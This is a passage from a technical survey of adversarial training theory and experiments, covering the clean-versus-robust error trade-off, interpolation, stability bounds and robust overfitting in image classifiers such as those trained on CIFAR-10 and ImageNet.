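An ℓ∞ adversary penalises the noise more than the signal. The noise weights are spread over 999 coordinates, and the absolute values of a typical unit-length vector with that many coordinates sum to about 25. A training radius of 0.01 therefore reduces the signal margin of 6 by 0.01, but the noise margin of 4.47 by about 0.25. The classifier shifts towards the signal, which is the opposite of its shift under the directed attack.

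The theorem therefore rules out the claim that training against the test-time attack always lowers error under that attack, but it is not an argument against adversarial training on large image sets with the usual ℓ∞ limit. In the experiments of Carmon and colleagues, such training was essential to robust accuracy in that setting.

### The trade-off between clean and robust error

Adversarial training often raises clean error even when it lowers robust error. Clarysse and colleagues distinguish two explanations from earlier work. Tsipras and co-authors (2019), among others, studied problems in which the classifier with the lowest clean error is not the one with the lowest robust error. Raghunathan and co-authors (2020) studied perturbations that never change the true class, and proved that fitting them can raise clean error when the sample is small, even without label noise.

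The classifier with the lowest clean error can differ from the one with the lowest robust error, however much data one collects. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 or −1 and matches the label y in 90% of examples. Each of a hundred further coordinates equals 0.3y plus standard normal noise. Their average has mean 0.3y and standard deviation 0.1, so its sign is wrong in only about 0.1% of examples. But an adversary with a radius of 0.6 can shift the mean of each of these coordinates from 0.3y to −0.3y. The first coordinate keeps its sign under this attack, so a classifier that uses only that coordinate has clean and robust errors of 10%.

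No classifier achieves both the low clean error and the low robust error. After the attack, the hundred weak coordinates of a positive example have the same distribution as those of an ordinary negative one. The first coordinate is 1 in 90% of the attacked positives and in 10% of the ordinary negatives. Any set of inputs is therefore at most nine times as common among attacked positives as among ordinary negatives. If a classifier misclassifies a fraction δ of ordinary negatives, it correctly classifies at most a fraction 9δ of attacked positives. The same holds with the classes exchanged, so a clean error of 1% in each class limits robust accuracy to 9%.

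In the model of Clarysse and colleagues, by contrast, the same classifier is best on both criteria, and the trade-off comes from a lack of data. The rise in clean error to 0.4% with 50 examples becomes negligible with 500. More data can remedy this sort of trade-off, and extra unlabelled data may be enough, as in the self-training experiments of the previous section. Clarysse and colleagues suspect that such remedies may not work against directed attacks, where every useful feature is open to attack, but they did not test this.

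### When more data raises clean error

More data can also make the clean error of an adversarially trained model worse. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, study this with the linear loss −y w·x and weights limited to the range from −W to W. Consider one coordinate, where y·x is normal with mean μ > 0 and standard deviation σ. They measure loss on unperturbed test data and report three patterns:

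- With a training radius well below μ, clean loss falls with every additional example.
- With a radius slightly below μ, it falls, then rises, then falls again.
- With a radius of μ or more, it may fall at first but eventually rises with every additional example.

The middle pattern appears to rest on a mistake in the proof. If u is the sample mean of y·x, training minimises −wu + ε_tr|w|. The solution is w = W when u > ε_tr, w = −W when u < −ε_tr, and w = 0 in between, the same zero-classifier threshold as before. Min and colleagues instead use W·sign(u − ε_tr·sign(u)), which they credit to *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020). For u between 0 and ε_tr, this formula gives w = −W, the allowed weight with the highest training loss.

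With the correct solution, when ε_tr < μ, more data always lowers clean loss because u becomes more likely to exceed the radius. The pattern for a strong adversary still holds. For example, with μ = 1, σ = 2, W = 1 and ε_tr = 1.5, the average clean loss is −0.30 with one training example, −0.32 with two and −0.006 with 100. The mean of a small sample often exceeds 1.5 by chance, and the classifier then gets the right sign. The mean of a large sample is close to 1, so training nearly always returns zero.

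ERM improves from −0.52 with two examples to nearly −1 with 100, so the difference between the two methods grows from about 0.2 to about 1. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' main claim that more data can widen the gap in clean error between robust and standard models.

The other results of Min and colleagues do not depend on the formula. One is a theorem for the 0–1 loss in a deliberately artificial model. The data lie in N columns, each with a positive point at height μ and a negative point at height −μ, and the classifier has a separate boundary height for each column. In columns with no training data, the boundary is set to zero, which classifies both points correctly. Suppose μ = 0.1 and ε_tr = 0.3. If the training data include a positive point, robust training pushes the boundary in that column down to −0.2, so the classifier mislabels the negative point at −0.1. Each new column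 in the training data adds an error, so more data always makes the classifier worse once the radius exceeds 2μ.

In the paper's simulations, clean error for a one-dimensional normal model with 0–1 loss and μ = σ = 1 fell with more data at radii up to 0.5 and rose at radii above 1. Between 0.7 and 1 it rose and then fell, so a temporary rise below the signal strength occurs with this loss. For a support vector machine in two dimensions with class means at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), clean error was already rising with sample size at a radius of 0.7. In linear regression, the change from falling to rising error came between 0.6 and 0.8 for normal inputs, but between 4 and 7 for inputs drawn from a shifted Poisson distribution. The critical radius therefore depends on the loss and the data as well as the signal strength.

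### Exact results in high dimension

For more general linear models, theorists let the number of examples n and the dimension d grow together at a fixed ratio. Random quantities such as γ then converge to fixed values, which makes exact error formulas possible. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2020) gives the limiting robust error of a linear classifier in terms of the size of the weights along the true direction, their size in all other directions, and their dual norm. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) covers any combination of an ℓp attack with an ℓp penalty on the weights.

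In these limits, the radius has to change with the dimension. If the weights are all of similar size, their dual norm grows like d^(1/q*) for an adversary limited in the ℓq norm, where 1/q + 1/q* = 1. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) therefore shrinks the radius like d^(−1/q*), which is 1/d for ℓ∞ attacks and 1/√d for ℓ2 attacks. A radius that shrinks faster has no effect in the limit, and one that shrinks more slowly allows the adversary to flip any label. Because the radius in such a theorem is rescaled, it does not carry over directly to images.

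The clearest result about the choice of radius is for linear regression with noiseless outcomes and an ℓ2 adversary. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, studies stochastic gradient descent (SGD) that uses a new example at every step, and recovers an earlier result that the parameter with the lowest worst-case loss depends on two critical radii. Up to the lower radius, it is the true parameter. Between the two radii, it is a shrunken version of the true parameter, as in ridge regression, and from the upper radius onwards it is zero.

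If the inputs are independent with variance 1, the critical radii are √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and √(π/2) ≈ 1.25. One can check them directly. Let the true parameter have length 1 and consider c times that parameter. The prediction error is then normal with standard deviation 1 − c, the adversary adds ε_tr·c to its absolute value, and

worst-case mean squared error = (1 − c)² + 2√(2/π)·ε_tr·c(1 − c) + ε_tr²c²

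This is lowest at c = 1 when ε_tr = 0.5, and at c = 0.5 when ε_tr = 1. At a test radius of 1, raising the training radius from 0.5 to 1 lowers the worst-case error from 1 to 0.90, but it raises the clean error from 0 to 0.25.

With unlimited data, the matching radius is best for worst-case loss by definition, and every training radius up to 0.80 gives the same model as ERM. This range shrinks when some directions in the data have little variance. With two directions of equal importance and variances of 1 and 0.01, the lower critical radius drops to about 0.11, while the upper one stays near 1.25. Above the lower radius, training first shrinks the weight on the low-variance direction.

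These critical radii describe the minimiser of the worst-case loss, which SGD reaches only approximately. Sabelli shows that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards this minimiser, whereas one does in ordinary noiseless regression. If SGD with a constant rate settles, it does so at a ridge solution whose penalty depends on both the learning rate and the radius. Some prediction error then remains even in the free range, where the minimiser has none, and it disappears only as the learning rate tends to zero. The analysis also uses a fresh example at every step, so it does not cover repeated passes over a small sample. Such passes allowed noise to displace the signal in the model of Clarysse and colleagues, where the best training radius was zero.

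## Theory of models that fit their training data perfectly

The linear classifiers of Clarysse and colleagues separate their training sets perfectly, as large neural networks usually do. Such interpolation often does little harm to clean error, although statisticians long treated it as a sign of overfitting. In regression with noisy outcomes, Chhor and co-authors proved in 2024 that the best interpolating estimators learn smooth functions at the same rate as the best estimators of any kind. In benign overfitting, as theorists call this, an estimator can follow the true function almost everywhere and have a narrow spike at each noisy training point, where fresh inputs almost never land.

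The consequences of fitting the training data perfectly depend on what the adversary can change. If it can only reweight the training examples, reweighting has no effect once every loss is zero, so DRO no longer affects which model training produces. If it can move inputs, it can move a test input onto a spike in the fitted function.

### Reweighting when every training loss is zero

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, study every method that repeatedly takes a step to lower a weighted training loss

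Σ qᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where the weights qᵢ sum to 1 and may change from step to step. ERM sets them all to 1/n. Importance weighting fixes them in advance, for example so that each group has the same total weight. DRO over a divergence ball and group DRO raise the weights of examples or groups with high loss.

Suppose losses cannot be negative and some model has zero loss on every training example. Its weighted loss is zero whatever the weights, and no model can do better. The same model is therefore optimal for ERM, for every fixed reweighting and for the worst case over all reweightings. The choice of weights matters only when no model can fit every example exactly. For example, if a model must predict the same constant for two examples with outcomes 1 and −1, minimising squared error gives a prediction of 0 under equal weights and 0.8 under weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

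An overparameterised model can usually interpolate in many ways, and the training algorithm determines which one it finds. For a linear model with squared loss, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the parameters by

−η Σ qᵢ(θ·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

Each gradient descent step for a linear model is a combination of the training inputs, and the example weights affect only the proportions. If x₁ = (1, 1, 0) has outcome 1 and x₂ = (0, 1, 1) has outcome −1, then a parameter vector θ that starts at zero always has the form ax₁ + bx₂, and the only such vector that fits both examples is (1, 0, −1). Adding any multiple of (1, −1, 1) would give another perfect fit, but gradient descent never moves in that direction. Weighting the examples 0.9 and 0.1 changes the path and speed of gradient descent, but it still converges to (1, 0, −1).

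Zhai and colleagues prove this for any linearly independent inputs, provided that the average training loss tends to zero. With a small enough learning rate, the loss tends to zero whenever each training example's weight converges to a positive value. They also trained a 784-dimensional linear model on six MNIST images, five zeros and a one. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

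The theorem extends to very wide, fully connected networks, whose parameters move so little in training that they behave almost like linear models. At any test input of length at most 1, the eventual predictions of reweighted training and ERM differ by at most a constant times width^(−1/4). The proof requires squared loss, a smooth activation function (which excludes ReLU), output weights that start at zero and a small learning rate.

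With the logistic loss, the training loss only approaches zero as the margins grow without limit. For a large margin m the loss is about exp(−m), and

q·exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log q))

The gradient from an example with margin m shrinks like exp(−m), so multiplying the example's weight by 100 has the same effect as lowering its margin by 4.6. This offset hardly matters once margins reach the hundreds, and a linear classifier approaches the same max-margin direction under any weights that settle at positive values. However, the shrinking gradient makes margins grow only like the logarithm of the number of steps, so the weights can influence the classifier for a long time.

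A small ridge-type penalty does not change the conclusion for wide networks. With squared loss, if the penalised model's training loss stays below κ, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most the order of √κ. The weights make a difference only when the penalty noticeably worsens the fit. In the six-image experiment, all three methods still reached the same parameters with a penalty strength of 0.1. At a strength of 10 the solutions differed, but the training loss no longer reached zero.

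Zhai and colleagues suggest several remedies. Because the final classifier depends on the training examples and the starting point, one can collect or generate more data, or start from a pretrained model. One can also require wider margins for small groups by dividing their margins by a constant in the loss. Dividing by 3, for example, makes the classifier leave the small group three times as much room. Adding a constant to the margins does not widen them in the long run, because it is equivalent to changing the group's weight. Another option is a loss that falls like 1/m instead of exp(−m) as the margin m grows. A weight q then turns 1/m into 1/(m/q), which rescales the margin, so its effect persists however large the margins become.

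The theorem shows that these methods end up close to ERM, but it does not show that ERM does badly on the target distribution. It assumes training without early stopping, although Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can help DRO on some easy tasks. It does not cover an adversary that moves inputs, as in a Wasserstein ball.

### Robust error in noiseless linear models

*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) examines how a model that fits its training data perfectly behaves when an adversary moves test inputs. In the paper's regression problem, outcomes are exactly θ*·x, where θ* has length 1 and the d coordinates of x are independent standard normal variables. The adversary can move x by a Euclidean distance of up to ε, but only in directions that leave the true outcome unchanged.

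Write the learned parameters as aθ* + v, where v is perpendicular to θ* and has length b. The error on an ordinary input is normal with variance (1 − a)² + b², and the adversary can add εb to its absolute value. Hence

robust squared error = (1 − a)² + b² + ε²b² + 2√(2/π)·εb·√((1 − a)² + b²)

Clean error depends equally on the missing signal, 1 − a, and the spurious part, b. The attack puts extra weight on b, so giving up some signal to reduce b can lower the error under attack.

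With five times as many dimensions as examples, gradient descent from zero converges to an interpolator with a = 0.2 and b = 0.4. Its clean error is 0.80, and at ε = 0.4 its robust error is 1.05, which is worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. For ridge regression with a penalty of λ = 8, the formulas that Donhauser and colleagues derive for large n and d give a ≈ 0.07 and b ≈ 0.15. The clean error rises to 0.88, but the robust error falls to 0.98. The gain is modest, since the penalised model barely beats a constant prediction, but label noise does not contribute to it. In linear regression, stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect as a ridge penalty.

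These regression models were trained without an adversary. Donhauser and colleagues explain that adversarial training would confuse the comparison. With ordinary ℓ2 perturbations, adversarial training prevents a linear regression from interpolating, as the shrinkage in Sabelli's model illustrates. With perturbations that never change the true outcome, it would reveal the direction of θ* to the learner.

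In classification, an adversarially trained linear model can interpolate because it only has to get the sign right on every perturbed example. Donhauser and colleagues studied this with ℓ∞ perturbations, noiseless labels that depend on a single coordinate, and eight times as many dimensions as examples. Reducing the ridge penalty brought robust training accuracy to 100%, and reducing it further raised both clean and robust test error. Early stopping also helped in simulations, though they did not prove this. Their theorem gives the limiting errors with and without a penalty, but only through an optimisation problem that has to be solved numerically.

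The proposed explanation is a conjecture supported by simulations. In high dimensions the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, so raising the smallest margin requires putting weight on coordinates specific to that example. Maximising the smallest margin therefore spreads weight over many coordinates and increases ‖w‖₁, which determines how much an ℓ∞ adversary can subtract from each margin. Training with a penalty mainly raises the average margin and can keep the weight on the true coordinate.

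Without a penalty, flipping some training labels lowered robust error, because the model could no longer separate the perturbed training set. A well-chosen ridge penalty did better at every noise level, and Donhauser and colleagues do not recommend adding wrong labels.

### Spikes at noisy training points

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, a paper from January 2026, derive limits for every interpolating estimator. Outcomes are f(x) plus noise with standard deviation σ, and inputs are spread fairly evenly over the unit cube in d dimensions. The smoothness of the unknown function f is β, where β = 1 roughly means that its slope is bounded. Without any interpolation requirement, the best achievable robust squared error is of order

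ε^(2·min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + d))

Now require the estimator to come within κ of every training outcome. Peng and Yang prove that this adds a term equal, up to constants, to the average over test inputs of

E[max over training points within ε of the test input of (|noise| − κ)₊²]

where (·)₊ replaces negative values by zero. At a training point the estimator has to match the noise to within κ, and the adversary moves the test input to the worst such point in reach. With no attack the term vanishes, which is why interpolation can be harmless for clean error.

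The size of the extra term depends on κ and on nεᵈ, which is roughly the number of training points within reach of a test input:

- If κ is at least a certain multiple of √(log n), the extra term does not worsen the rate. The largest of n normal noise values is itself of this order, so the estimator hardly needs to fit any noise.
- If κ is at most a fixed multiple of σ and nεᵈ is small, the extra term is of order nεᵈ.
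- If κ is that small and nεᵈ does not shrink, robust error does not tend to zero. Once nεᵈ exceeds a multiple of log n, robust error grows like log(nεᵈ).

For κ between these ranges, the error shrinks more slowly than any power of n unless the radius is extremely small.

More data can make an interpolating estimator less robust. On the interval from 0 to 1, an adversary who can move inputs by up to ε = 0.001 can reach a training point from about 18% of test inputs when n = 100 and from 86% when n = 1,000. When n = 10,000, a typical test input has 20 training points within that distance, and the largest squared noise among 20 values averages about five times the noise variance.

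In one of Peng and Yang's simulations, with 80 noisy observations of a cubic function, a smoothing estimator had a median loss of 0.072 without an attack and 0.158 under an attack of radius 0.05. For an interpolating estimator with the optimal clean rate, the median loss rose from 0.093 to 0.827 under the same attack.

Donhauser and colleagues compared particular interpolators with their penalised versions, so another interpolator might have done better. Peng and Yang rule out that possibility for noisy regression, regardless of how the estimator was trained. But the extra term in their result disappears when there is no noise, so it cannot explain the noiseless results.

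They conclude that no network that nearly interpolates can reach the optimal robustness, whatever its architecture. This result doesn't carry over easily to images. If 50,000 inputs were spread evenly over a 3,072-dimensional cube, the chance that any of them lay within 8/255 of a test input in every coordinate would be below 10^(−3,000), and the extra term would be negligible. Real photographs cluster far more closely, which violates the assumption of an even spread.

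### Robust memorisation around the training points

A classifier can also fit its training set robustly and still fail under attack on new inputs. Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ask how large a network must be to do this. They assume that inputs are bounded, that the two classes are more than 2ε apart, and that a network whose number of parameters grows like a power of the dimension D achieves low clean error but is not robust.

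A second network, built from this one, returns a training point's label everywhere within ε of that point and copies the original network elsewhere. Because the classes are more than 2ε apart, the ε-balls around training points of opposite classes do not overlap, and any test input inside a ball has the label of its centre. Clean error therefore stays low, and robust training error is close to zero. Robust test error remains high because the network is unchanged around most new inputs.

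Checking whether an input lies in a particular ball takes about D parameters, so N training points require about N·D extra parameters, up to logarithmic factors, which is the same product as in the law of robustness. By contrast, Li and Li prove that for some distributions satisfying their assumptions, a ReLU network needs a number of parameters exponential in D to achieve low robust test error.

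The lower bound is for a worst-case distribution, and photographs may be much easier. Li and Li also trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10. A tenfold increase in width raised robust training accuracy from 64% to 99.6% and robust test accuracy from 43% to 50%. Most of the extra capacity was used for memorisation, but the network that fitted its training set best also had the highest robust test accuracy.

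The size bounds do not show that adversarial training would find the memorising network. For this, Li and Li analyse a two-layer convolutional network on artificial images. Each image consists of several patches, one with a signal of length α that indicates the class, and the rest with random noise. The adversary can change only the signal, and its radius is so close to α that the attacked signal has a length of less than about α/√D. Training goes through three phases:

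1. The network begins to learn the signal.
2. Learning of the signal nearly stops, because the attack leaves too little of it to reduce the loss much further.
3. The network memorises the noise in each training image until it classifies the attacked images correctly.

The resulting clean test error and robust training error tend to zero, but robust test error is close to 1/2 or higher. Memorising the noise in the training images gives no protection on new images, because their noise is different. As in the linear model of Clarysse and colleagues, an attack on the signal alone leads training to fit the noise, although a classifier that used only the signal would be robust.

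Li and Li's simulation goes slightly beyond the theorem. With 20 training images, the network reached 100% robust training accuracy, 98.5% clean test accuracy and 17.5% robust test accuracy. However, α and the radius were both 10, so the adversary could erase the signal completely and no classifier could have exceeded about 50% robust accuracy.

### Algorithmic stability

Another line of theory analyses the training process without assuming a particular data model. Algorithmic stability measures how much replacing one training example changes the trained model. If the replacement changes the loss on any test example by at most s, the expected generalisation gap is also at most s, because the loss on a training example is then within s of what it would be if the model had not trained on that example.

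Imagine running stochastic gradient descent twice, on training sets that differ in one example, with the same starting point and the same random order. Suppose the loss is convex and smooth, its slope with respect to the parameters is at most L, and the learning rate η is small. A step on a shared example does not push the two runs apart. A step on the differing example can add 2ηL to their distance, but this happens only once in n steps on average. After T steps the difference in loss is therefore at most about

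2ηL²T/n

For smooth non-convex losses, *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) quotes a bound from Hardt and co-authors of order T^q/n, where q is between 0 and 1. The bound shrinks as n grows.

The maximum in the adversarial loss removes the smoothness. For a linear classifier the adversary subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the margin, and the slope of |wⱼ| jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. If one run has wⱼ = 0.001 and the other has wⱼ = −0.001, the attacks on a shared example point in opposite directions, and the gradients can differ by about 2ε although the two models are almost identical. If J is the largest such jump, every step can add ηJ to the distance, including steps on shared examples. *PRBench* (2025) includes a one-step lemma of this kind. In the convex case the bound becomes

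2ηL²T/n + ηJLT

The new term grows with the number of steps and doesn't shrink with more data. It is also proportional to the radius, because J is. With L = 1, η = 0.01, J = 0.01, n = 50,000 and T = 100,000, the ordinary bound is 0.04 and the new term is 10. For a loss between 0 and 1, a term that large makes the bound uninformative about the actual gap.

A large upper bound does not prove that the gap is large, so lower bounds matter too. *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2021) derives both kinds of bound and argues that the non-differentiable loss makes adversarial training less stable than ordinary training. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao and colleagues, 2022) concludes that when T is large, robust test accuracy falls as the radius ε grows, at a rate between the orders of ε√T and εT. It also shows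 that early stopping, cyclic learning rates and averaging the weights over training improve stability in theory.

*Uniformly Stable Algorithms* proposes smoothing the loss with a Moreau envelope, which replaces the loss at θ with the minimum over θ′ of the loss at θ′ plus a penalty proportional to the squared distance between θ and θ′. For example, this turns the sharp corner of |w| into a small parabola. The paper reports that the method also reduces robust overfitting in experiments.

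Other stability analyses make weaker assumptions. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) averages over examples instead of taking the worst replacement, so its bounds reflect the data distribution. *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training* avoids special assumptions about the adversarial loss and considers how much the attack magnifies small differences between models. It attributes robust overfitting to the sign function in the PGD attack, because a tiny change in a gradient can flip its sign and reverse a full step.

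### Benign overfitting under attack

Interpolation can also coexist with low robust error. Chen, Cao and Gu proved in 2023 that adversarially trained linear classifiers can interpolate and still have nearly optimal clean and robust error on certain mixtures of two classes, as long as the perturbations are moderate. Another group extended this result to two-layer networks in 2024. That same year, however, Hao and Zhang showed that in linear regression with substantial noise, an interpolator's robust error can grow without limit even as its clean error approaches the optimum.

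*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, preprint, April 2026) adds a positive result for a simplified vision transformer. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention to weight each patch. The simplified version has one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer. As in Li and Li's model, one patch contains the signal and the others contain Gaussian noise. The signal is one of two perpendicular vectors of length S, depending on the class, and the adversary can move every patch by a Euclidean distance of up to ε.

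Let ρ = S/(σ√d) be the signal-to-noise ratio, where σ is the noise level per coordinate and d the dimension of a patch. The outcome depends on the radius:

- For ε up to the order of S/log h, where h is the width of the attention layer, training resembles ordinary training and the attention mechanism learns to favour the signal. Nρ² must be at least a constant.
- For larger ε, up to some fraction of S, the attack prevents attention from learning. All patches keep nearly equal weight and the network behaves like a linear model. Training takes longer by a factor equal to the number of patches, and Nρ² must be at least of order 1/κ, where κ is the target training loss.
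- For ε ≥ S, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

In the two lower ranges, robust training loss falls to κ, and with high probability

robust test error ≤ exp(−C·dρ²(1 − ε/S)²)

for some constant C. The theorem requires d to be larger than N², so dρ² is large and the bound is tiny unless the radius is close to its limit.

Zhang and colleagues describe the limit on the radius as almost tight, but this is true only up to a constant factor. The two signals are perpendicular, so the point halfway between them is about 0.71S from each. An adversary with that radius can move both classes to the halfway point, where no classifier can have a robust error below 50%. The unspecified fraction of S in the middle range must therefore be below 0.71.

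Their experiments on synthetic data had at most 22 training examples and 100 test examples. As predicted, accuracy was high on one side of a boundary where Nρ² was roughly constant and low on the other. The same pattern appeared on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet after they added Gaussian noise to the images to control the signal-to-noise ratio.

Li and Li get the opposite result from similar data mainly because their adversary leaves almost no signal. At D = 10,000, their attack leaves less than about 1% of the signal, so memorising noise is the easiest way to fit the attacked training set. In the transformer model, a fixed fraction of the signal survives, and with enough examples it contributes more to the fit than the noise does. In these models, an adversarially trained network can therefore safely fit its training data perfectly if the attack leaves a strong signal that all examples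 of a class share.

The lack of label noise also matters. In the transformer model, each image contains the correct signal for its label, so interpolation never forces the network to give a wrong answer. In Peng and Yang's regression problem, interpolating a noisy outcome always creates an error at that training point, and the harm from these errors depends on how many such points the adversary can reach.

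Even where overfitting is benign, a penalty or early stopping might give a lower robust error. Zhang and colleagues bound the error of the interpolating network, whereas Donhauser and colleagues compare an interpolating model with a penalised one. In their linear classification problem, the penalised model had a lower robust error even without label noise or perturbations across the true boundary.

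## Measurements of robust overfitting in image classifiers

Testing a deep network repeatedly during training shows how its test error changes as it fits the training data more closely. Rice and colleagues did this for adversarial training on four image data sets and found robust overfitting on all of them, meaning that robust test error reached a minimum partway through training and then rose. In ordinary training, test error usually keeps falling or levels off, so practitioners commonly train deep networks for as long as possible.

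### Training runs on four data sets

Rice and colleagues used the data sets SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. Most runs used ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network. Runs with ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 used a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and ten times the basic number of channels per layer, and ImageNet runs used ResNet50.

Training on the three smaller data sets lasted 200 epochs, or passes through the training images. The learning rate started at 0.1 (0.01 for SVHN) and dropped by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 150. The PGD attack took ten steps, each of size 2/255 within a radius of 8/255 for the ℓ∞ norm, and of size 15/255 within a radius of 128/255 for the ℓ2 norm.

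On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ model's robust test error fell to 43.2% just after the first drop in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. Clean test error fell from 13.9% to 13.4% over the same period, so neither it nor the training curves would have revealed the overfitting.

In the table, "best" is the lowest robust test error of any checkpoint (a saved copy of the network's parameters). "Final" is the average over the last five epochs, with the standard deviation across those epochs. All errors are percentages.

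| Data set | Norm | Radius | Best robust error | Final robust error | Rise | Clean error, best → final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 ± 0.4 | 6.6 | 10.2 → 10.0 |
| SVHN | ℓ2 | 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 ± 0.3 | 1.2 | 7.2 → 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 ± 0.4 | 8.2 | 13.9 → 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 ± 0.5 | 2.7 | 11.3 → 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 ± 0.4 | 6.7 | 47.3 → 45.9 |
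| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 ± 0.1 | 5.7 | 37.5 → 39.9 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 ± 8.9 | 22.8 | 37.0 → 50.5 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 76/255 | 63.0 | 94.8 ± 1.2 | 31.8 | 40.1 → 63.2 |

The ImageNet rows show the largest rises but are the weakest evidence. Rice and colleagues continued training two publicly released models rather than training their own from scratch. Over the ℓ∞ model's last five epochs, the standard deviation was 8.9 points for robust error and 14.3 points for clean error. The rise in robust error is probably real, because the released model started at 66.4%, well below the final average of 85.5%. But clean error rose as well, so these models may have deteriorated more generally. The paper also gives three different radii for the ℓ2 model: 76/255 in its tables, 128/255 in the main text and 3 in the appendix.

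Even after robust overfitting, adversarial training has lower robust error than ERM. The final CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 48.6% of test images under attack, whereas the network that Carmon and colleagues trained without an adversary had no robust accuracy at the same radius.

### Choosing a checkpoint without the test set

Random fluctuation alone would make the "best" error lower than the "final" error, because "best" is the minimum of many test measurements and "final" is an average of five. At the end of the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ run, the error had a standard deviation of 0.41 points. If it fluctuated independently by that much around a constant level, the lowest of 200 values would typically be about 1.1 points below the average, a small part of the 8.2-point rise. For SVHN with the ℓ2 norm, the same calculation gives 0.7 points, more than half of the 1.2-point rise.

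Choosing a checkpoint by its test error makes the reported error too low, because the test set is no longer independent of the model. Rice and colleagues therefore held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images as a validation set and kept the ResNet18 checkpoint with the lowest robust error on them. Its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

With a validation set of this size, an error near 47% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, but comparisons between checkpoints can be more precise. All checkpoints are evaluated on the same images, so an unusually hard validation set raises all their errors together and has less effect on their ranking.

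The best epoch to stop training depends on the training settings, so choosing it by validation would work better than fixing it in advance. In the SVHN run with the ℓ2 norm, robust test error began to rise after the ninth epoch, long before the learning rate first dropped.

### Plain adversarial training and TRADES

Early stopping changed how researchers should compare training methods. TRADES, the 2019 method that Carmon and colleagues combined with unlabelled images, adds a penalty on changed predictions to the clean loss. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, write its loss for one example as

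ℓ(θ; x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

where p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network assigns to x, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose there are two classes and an attack lowers the probability of the correct one from 0.9 to 0.6. The clean loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23, so the total with β = 6 is about 1.46. Plain adversarial training uses only the loss on the attacked image, which is 0.51. The second term of TRADES does not involve the label, so it applies even when the original prediction was wrong.

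TRADES had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers generally regarded as a substantial improvement over plain adversarial training. With the same network and the same 20-step attack, Rice and colleagues obtained 42.3% from plain adversarial training by keeping the checkpoint with the lowest test error. In their own TRADES run, robust error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6% when training continued. Their full results, measured with their own slightly stronger attack, give the same 50.6% but a best error of 45.0%, so the rise under a single attack may be closer to 5.6 percentage points than 6.5.

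The public TRADES code stops at epoch 76, one epoch after the learning rate drops. When Rice and colleagues reproduced TRADES on its full 100-epoch schedule, the checkpoint just after that drop had the lowest test error. The published result therefore already benefited from early stopping.

A fair comparison of TRADES with plain adversarial training requires early stopping for both, but TRADES still had a small advantage in robust accuracy in later tests. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, selected checkpoints on 1,024 validation images and tested them with a stronger combination of attacks. Robust accuracy was 51.9% for TRADES and 50.8% for plain adversarial training, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points over ten runs for the latter. Clean accuracy was about 2 points lower for TRADES.

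### Stronger attacks and longer training

Rice and colleagues measured robust accuracy with a ten-step PGD attack, which might miss harmful perturbations more often at some checkpoints than at others. Weak attacks can overestimate robust accuracy. In an extreme example from Gowal and colleagues, a network trained with a variant of adversarial training called MART had 71.1% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD but 60.6% under their stronger attacks.

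Dong and colleagues measured the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under several attacks. Between the best and final checkpoints, accuracy fell from 52.6% to 44.9% under ten-step PGD, and from 51.2% to 42.7% under 1,000-step PGD. Under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, it fell from 47.7% to 41.8%. The decline is therefore not caused by using a short PGD search, although its size depends on the attack.

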